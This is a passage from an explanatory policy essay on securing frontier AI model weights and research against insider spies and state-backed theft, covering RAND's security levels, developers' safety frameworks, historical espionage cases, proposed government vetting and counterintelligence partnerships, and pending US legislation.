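| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, $1 billion and a leading state's support | Supervised access for everyone, and protection equal to that of highly classified information |

A recruited engineer can fall under more than one security level. The insider at SL3 has access but few resources. Once a foreign service gives the engineer training, money and a safe way to communicate, the attack belongs at SL4 or SL5.

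To guard against insiders, RAND largely recommends giving fewer people access to the weights, and giving those people software that lets them use a model without copying it. Some of the experts thought the weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

At SL4, hardware also limits how fast data can leave. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one gigabyte a day, copying them would take about five and a half years. This limit works equally well against a thief, a coerced employee and a Russian intelligence officer, because it doesn't depend on knowing who is copying the data.

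A company's ideas remain exposed because an engineer can explain an important training technique in a few minutes, and a rival with enough chips can then use it in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing research into compartments, so that a planted intelligence officer learns only one part. They say such an officer would still be difficult to detect, and that security clearances would be a more direct but "still imperfect" defence.

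#### How long the top level would take

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Gekker and colleagues have since estimated that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They expect SL5 to take five years or more, with active government support. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

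The SL5 Task Force hopes to move faster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, chip providers and national security leaders. The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch it on within six months of deciding to. Because this is an aim rather than a forecast, it doesn't quite contradict the longer estimate, but both can hardly be right about how much work remains.

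The draft has the most detailed plan for staff. It sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, and everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a version of the government's clearance questionnaire that relies on sources an employer may lawfully use. Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work, and those at the fourth and above must also give notice of travel. Only people at the fifth level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present.

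A company that copied the plan would face the legal problems of asking candidates about foreign relatives, and it still could not check most of their answers against government files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited". They leave open whether any company can reach SL5 without classified contracts, intelligence sharing or a new law.

### What the developers promise to stop

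The companies claim much less than SL5 security in their own safety frameworks. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy so that its ASL-3 Security Standard, which it was about to apply to its most capable model, no longer covered "sophisticated insiders" or "state-compromised insiders". Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

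Anthropic used "sophisticated insider" to mean someone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. The exclusion therefore covered the employees whom a foreign service would most like to recruit. Anthropic may still have had some defences against them, but it declined to vouch for those defences.

The policy has since changed a good deal. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. In February, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, partly because it reasons that a single company may be unable to stop the strongest states. The version in force since July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk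 reports and outside review. Outsiders could learn more about insiders from a frank risk report than they did from a fixed standard, but a company can more easily miss a roadmap goal than break a commitment to pause.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends protection broadly in line with SL2 for models that could greatly help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. It reserves SL3 and SL4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. Since SL2 does not cover insider threats, the SL2 recommendation does not, on its face, call for protection from Google's own staff, though Google may well do more than it recommends.

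The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists kinds of control, such as restricted access, layered defences and audits. It does not tie them to a RAND security level, so a reader can't tell whether the controls are expected to stop an engineer working for a foreign state. OpenAI also committed to halting development of any model that reached its highest risk category until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

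In their April letter, the senators asked each company whether it could "robustly secure model weights and other sensitive insights" from Chinese attackers. Judging by these frameworks, none of the companies could in 2025.

### Are the companies already penetrated?

Jacob Coxon said he was 90% sure that China had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on his own impressions and office talk. According to NDTV, he also warned that insiders would let Beijing steal models at any time. This second claim is stronger, because a spy who works on the billing system may not have access to the weights. Gladstone AI drew on more interviews when it judged that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading laboratory, but it did not name a spy either.

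The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *An All-of-Society Approach to US Counterintelligence* describes a more specific case. A researcher at a large American company resigned, saying she had to help family in China. Extra monitoring before she left reportedly showed that she had been in regular contact with Chinese government agents and had been passing them information. The company was a client of Strider Technologies, which sells intelligence on such threats. The story is plausible and a good argument for checking the logs of people who resign, but outsiders can't verify it because nobody has published the company's name or any records.

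Better evidence would be an indictment, a declassified intelligence report, or an unpublished technique turning up in a rival's code. None of these appears to have publicly linked an OpenAI or Anthropic employee to Chinese intelligence. That is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

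Coxon's 90% figure could also be right even if any particular employee is very unlikely to be a spy. If a company has 5,000 staff, and each has a one in 2,000 chance of secretly working for a foreign service, the chance that at least one of them does is about 92%. Yet any particular employee is 99.95% likely to be innocent. The estimate therefore gives the company a reason to limit everyone's access, but not to suspect any individual.

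### Spies who lasted for years inside the government

Even with the government's powers, AI companies would not necessarily be safe from spies. Three American agencies had those powers, or could call on them, and each employed a spy for years.

Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who passed two polygraphs, worked in counterintelligence. Within about a year of his first sale to Moscow in 1985, the agency was losing its Soviet sources, and at least ten of them died. In 1989 a colleague reported that he was living far beyond his salary. The inquiry made little progress until 1992, when investigators compared his bank deposits with the lunches he had reported having with a Soviet diplomat and found that the deposits tended to come just after the lunches. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

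Robert Hanssen was an FBI counterintelligence agent who spied for Moscow, with breaks, from 1979 to 2001. The bureau never gave him a polygraph. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash, and nobody followed it up. Hanssen repeatedly searched the bureau's case database for his own name to learn whether he was under suspicion. The system logged the searches, but nobody reviewed the log in time. Meanwhile the FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley, who was put on leave for more than a year. The bureau identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer, reportedly $7 million, for a file that included a recording of Hanssen's voice.

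**Ana Montes** became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba. Cuban intelligence had recruited her before she joined in 1985, and the agency's vetting of new staff failed to catch her. She took almost no money. She memorised documents at work and typed them up at home, which left no copies to trace. A colleague reported his suspicions in 1996, but an investigator interviewed her and closed the matter. The investigator reopened it in 2000 when he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

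In all three cases, a colleague or relative had noticed warning signs years before the arrest. A company can act on such signs without any new law. But to complete their investigations, investigators needed bank records, a purchased Russian file or secret intelligence about Cuba, and a company could not lawfully obtain any of these itself.

The three cases are old, and they are famous because they were disasters. They can't be used to estimate how many people the clearance system deterred or rejected, and the government has since replaced periodic checks with continuous vetting. Even so, Jack Teixeira, a young airman with a Top Secret clearance, shared classified documents with online friends until his arrest in April 2023. His superiors had caught him taking notes on classified material months earlier and let him keep his access. Government powers improve the odds of catching an insider,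 mostly by helping investigators confirm an existing suspicion.

### Feith's counterintelligence threshold

Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, made the broadest recent proposal in testimony to the House Intelligence Committee in 2026. He argued that a startup can become strategically important within months, when a prototype suddenly works, and that the US government has no systematic way of noticing. Officials often find out only when the company wins a defence contract or discovers a spy. A company reaches what he called its "counterintelligence threshold" when Chinese intelligence has every reason to want its technology.

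He proposed a partnership that grows with the company. Once it crossed the threshold, the government would offer it:

- better intelligence on threats;
- a named counterintelligence contact;
- voluntary security assessments and help with cyber defence;
- guidance on insiders;
- advice on foreign investors and partners.

The company would take on obligations later, if it accepted classified information or sensitive contracts. He wanted a firmer agreement with the leading AI laboratories, in which the government would provide classified warnings and help with vetting and investigations, and the laboratories would meet serious security standards in return.

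Most of these proposals seem sensible, and a named contact is the easiest to provide. A founder who receives a strange offer from abroad should not have to look up a switchboard number. But the FBI already has private-sector coordinators in its field offices, and a contact who can't open an investigation is of limited use. The reported vacancies in the FBI's counterintelligence squads are therefore a bigger obstacle than the lack of a named contact.

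Feith did not specify the threshold, which would be hard to set. A threshold based on past contracts or revenue would miss the young companies he has in mind. If officials used their judgment instead, founders would want to know who decides and whether the label will scare off foreign investors. The list of companies would also be worth stealing, since a foreign intelligence service could learn from it which startups the American government considers most important.

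#### Agencies that also buy and regulate

Companies also have reason to hesitate because the government that offers them protection is their customer and regulator. In 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a contract dispute, then restricted foreigners' access to two of the company's models. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, wants the administration to extend disclosure under a June 2026 executive order to any model that matches or beats its developer's best, whatever its stage of development. A laboratory that opened its records to a counterintelligence team might reasonably wonder whether other government officials would use them to decide what it must disclose.

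Congress could reduce this fear with a legal barrier between the two roles. The 2015 act on sharing cyber threat information already bars agencies, with some exceptions, from using what companies share to regulate their lawful activities. With a similar rule for referrals about staff, the government would give up a little regulatory information in return for earlier reports of spies, which looks like a good trade. The rule would not, however, stop an angry official from delaying a contract.

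### Government vetting and clearances

Gekker and colleagues propose adapting the government's background checks to private laboratories, with several clearance levels that determine who may access model weights, code and sensitive research. In their survey of more than 20 leaders and experts, this proposal ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness but was not in the top ten for importance. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance.

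Coxon has gone further, calling for mandatory background checks and security modelled on a nationalised industry. Nationalised laboratories might still be vulnerable to spies. As Feith noted, Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from guarded sites.

A check against intelligence files would help most in identifying recruited employees and false identities. It would help little with coercion, which may begin after the check and leave no record in the United States.

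The main danger of such a scheme is that a mistaken match in a secret database could in effect bar an honest engineer from the industry, without his being allowed to see the match. A tolerable scheme would cover only people who can copy weights or read the most sensitive research, and would apply the same checks to citizens and foreigners. It would also need a deadline for the agency's answer and a right of appeal to someone outside both the agency and the company.

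The government ordinarily gives full clearances only to citizens, so requiring them for all sensitive work would exclude many of the people who do it. It makes more sense to clear a few people at each laboratory, such as the security chief, a lawyer and one senior executive, so that somebody can receive a classified warning. They would still need the agency's permission to act on it.

#### The record of the China Initiative

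The U.S. Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue Chinese economic espionage, including the theft of trade secrets. But prosecutors later brought many cases against academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions on grant forms, often without alleging that they had stolen anything.

In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and 148 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though the final rate would differ because some cases were still open and some suspects were abroad. But several prosecutions of professors had failed, including the case against Gang Chen.

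The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its National Security Division, said he had found no racial bias in the programme's decisions, but that its name and the way it grouped cases had created a harmful perception of bias. The Cipher Brief, which favours a much larger counterintelligence effort, acknowledges the criticism that the initiative discriminated against Asian Americans. It argues that a public strategy, open to scrutiny, is the best protection against a repeat.

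The harm extended beyond the people charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and reported in 2023 that 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, and not everyone who thinks about leaving goes. Still, if an AI laboratory lost even a small share of its best researchers this way, a rival would gain their knowledge without any espionage.

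This history matters most for the coerced engineer. The company depends on him to report a threat against his parents. If he expects the report to end his career or get him prosecuted, he may instead cooperate with the foreign service in return for its promise to leave his family alone.

### Binding standards and the bills in Congress

Voluntary help leaves each company free to spend too little. Gekker and colleagues point out that a company pays for extra security while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. A company that slows down to protect its secrets may also fall behind one that doesn't. A common legal minimum would ease both problems, and their paper suggests combining it with subsidies, tax incentives or some legal protection for companies that follow verified good practice. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to develop the hardware,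 software, facilities and personnel security that the top level requires.

Congress has mostly approached the subject from the side:

- The annual defence act that became law in December 2025 told the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for companies that supply it with AI, and to include risks from their workforce. This reaches a laboratory only through its defence contracts.
- The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan House bill of June 2025, proposed that the NSA write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft. The agency would also study which levels of security need substantial government involvement, including vetting and counterintelligence.
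- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI.

None of these would require a commercial laboratory to defend itself against a recruited employee. The senators also asked in their letter whether companies have a policy of notifying the government when a foreign actor may have taken their secrets. A law could require them to do so. It should protect companies that report promptly, because a company that expects to be punished for finding a spy has a reason to stop looking.

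#### What stricter security would do to research

Protecting ideas against a leading state would require restrictions that few people expected when they joined a commercial laboratory in San Francisco. The fourth security level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which is meant to withstand such a state's ordinary operations, includes strict rules on foreign travel, reports on personal relationships, reviews of publications and social media, and searches when people leave secure areas. The fifth adds a ban on remote work with the most sensitive techniques, and possibly living quarters on site.

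Compartments would also slow the work, because AI researchers often need to combine findings from several projects. The delay would matter because the field moves so quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. If researchers can't talk to one another, the company may fail to invent new techniques while protecting its old ones.

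A company does not have to impose the strictest rules on everyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier AI companies could adopt the first two levels with little disruption, and that a normal company could probably manage the third, which includes an insider-threat programme. These three levels would deal with many careless leakers and thieves. The heavier measures are easier to justify for a small team with an unusually valuable secret than for a whole workforce.

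Security rules can also deter employees from raising legitimate concerns. An employee who must report outside contacts and clear anything he publishes will find it harder to tell a regulator that a model is dangerous or that the security programme is failing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection as early as their second level, and Grassley's bill would add a legal remedy for employees who suffered retaliation. Any law that gives companies more power to watch their staff should include similar protections, since an employee's complaint may be the only warning a company gets of a security flaw.
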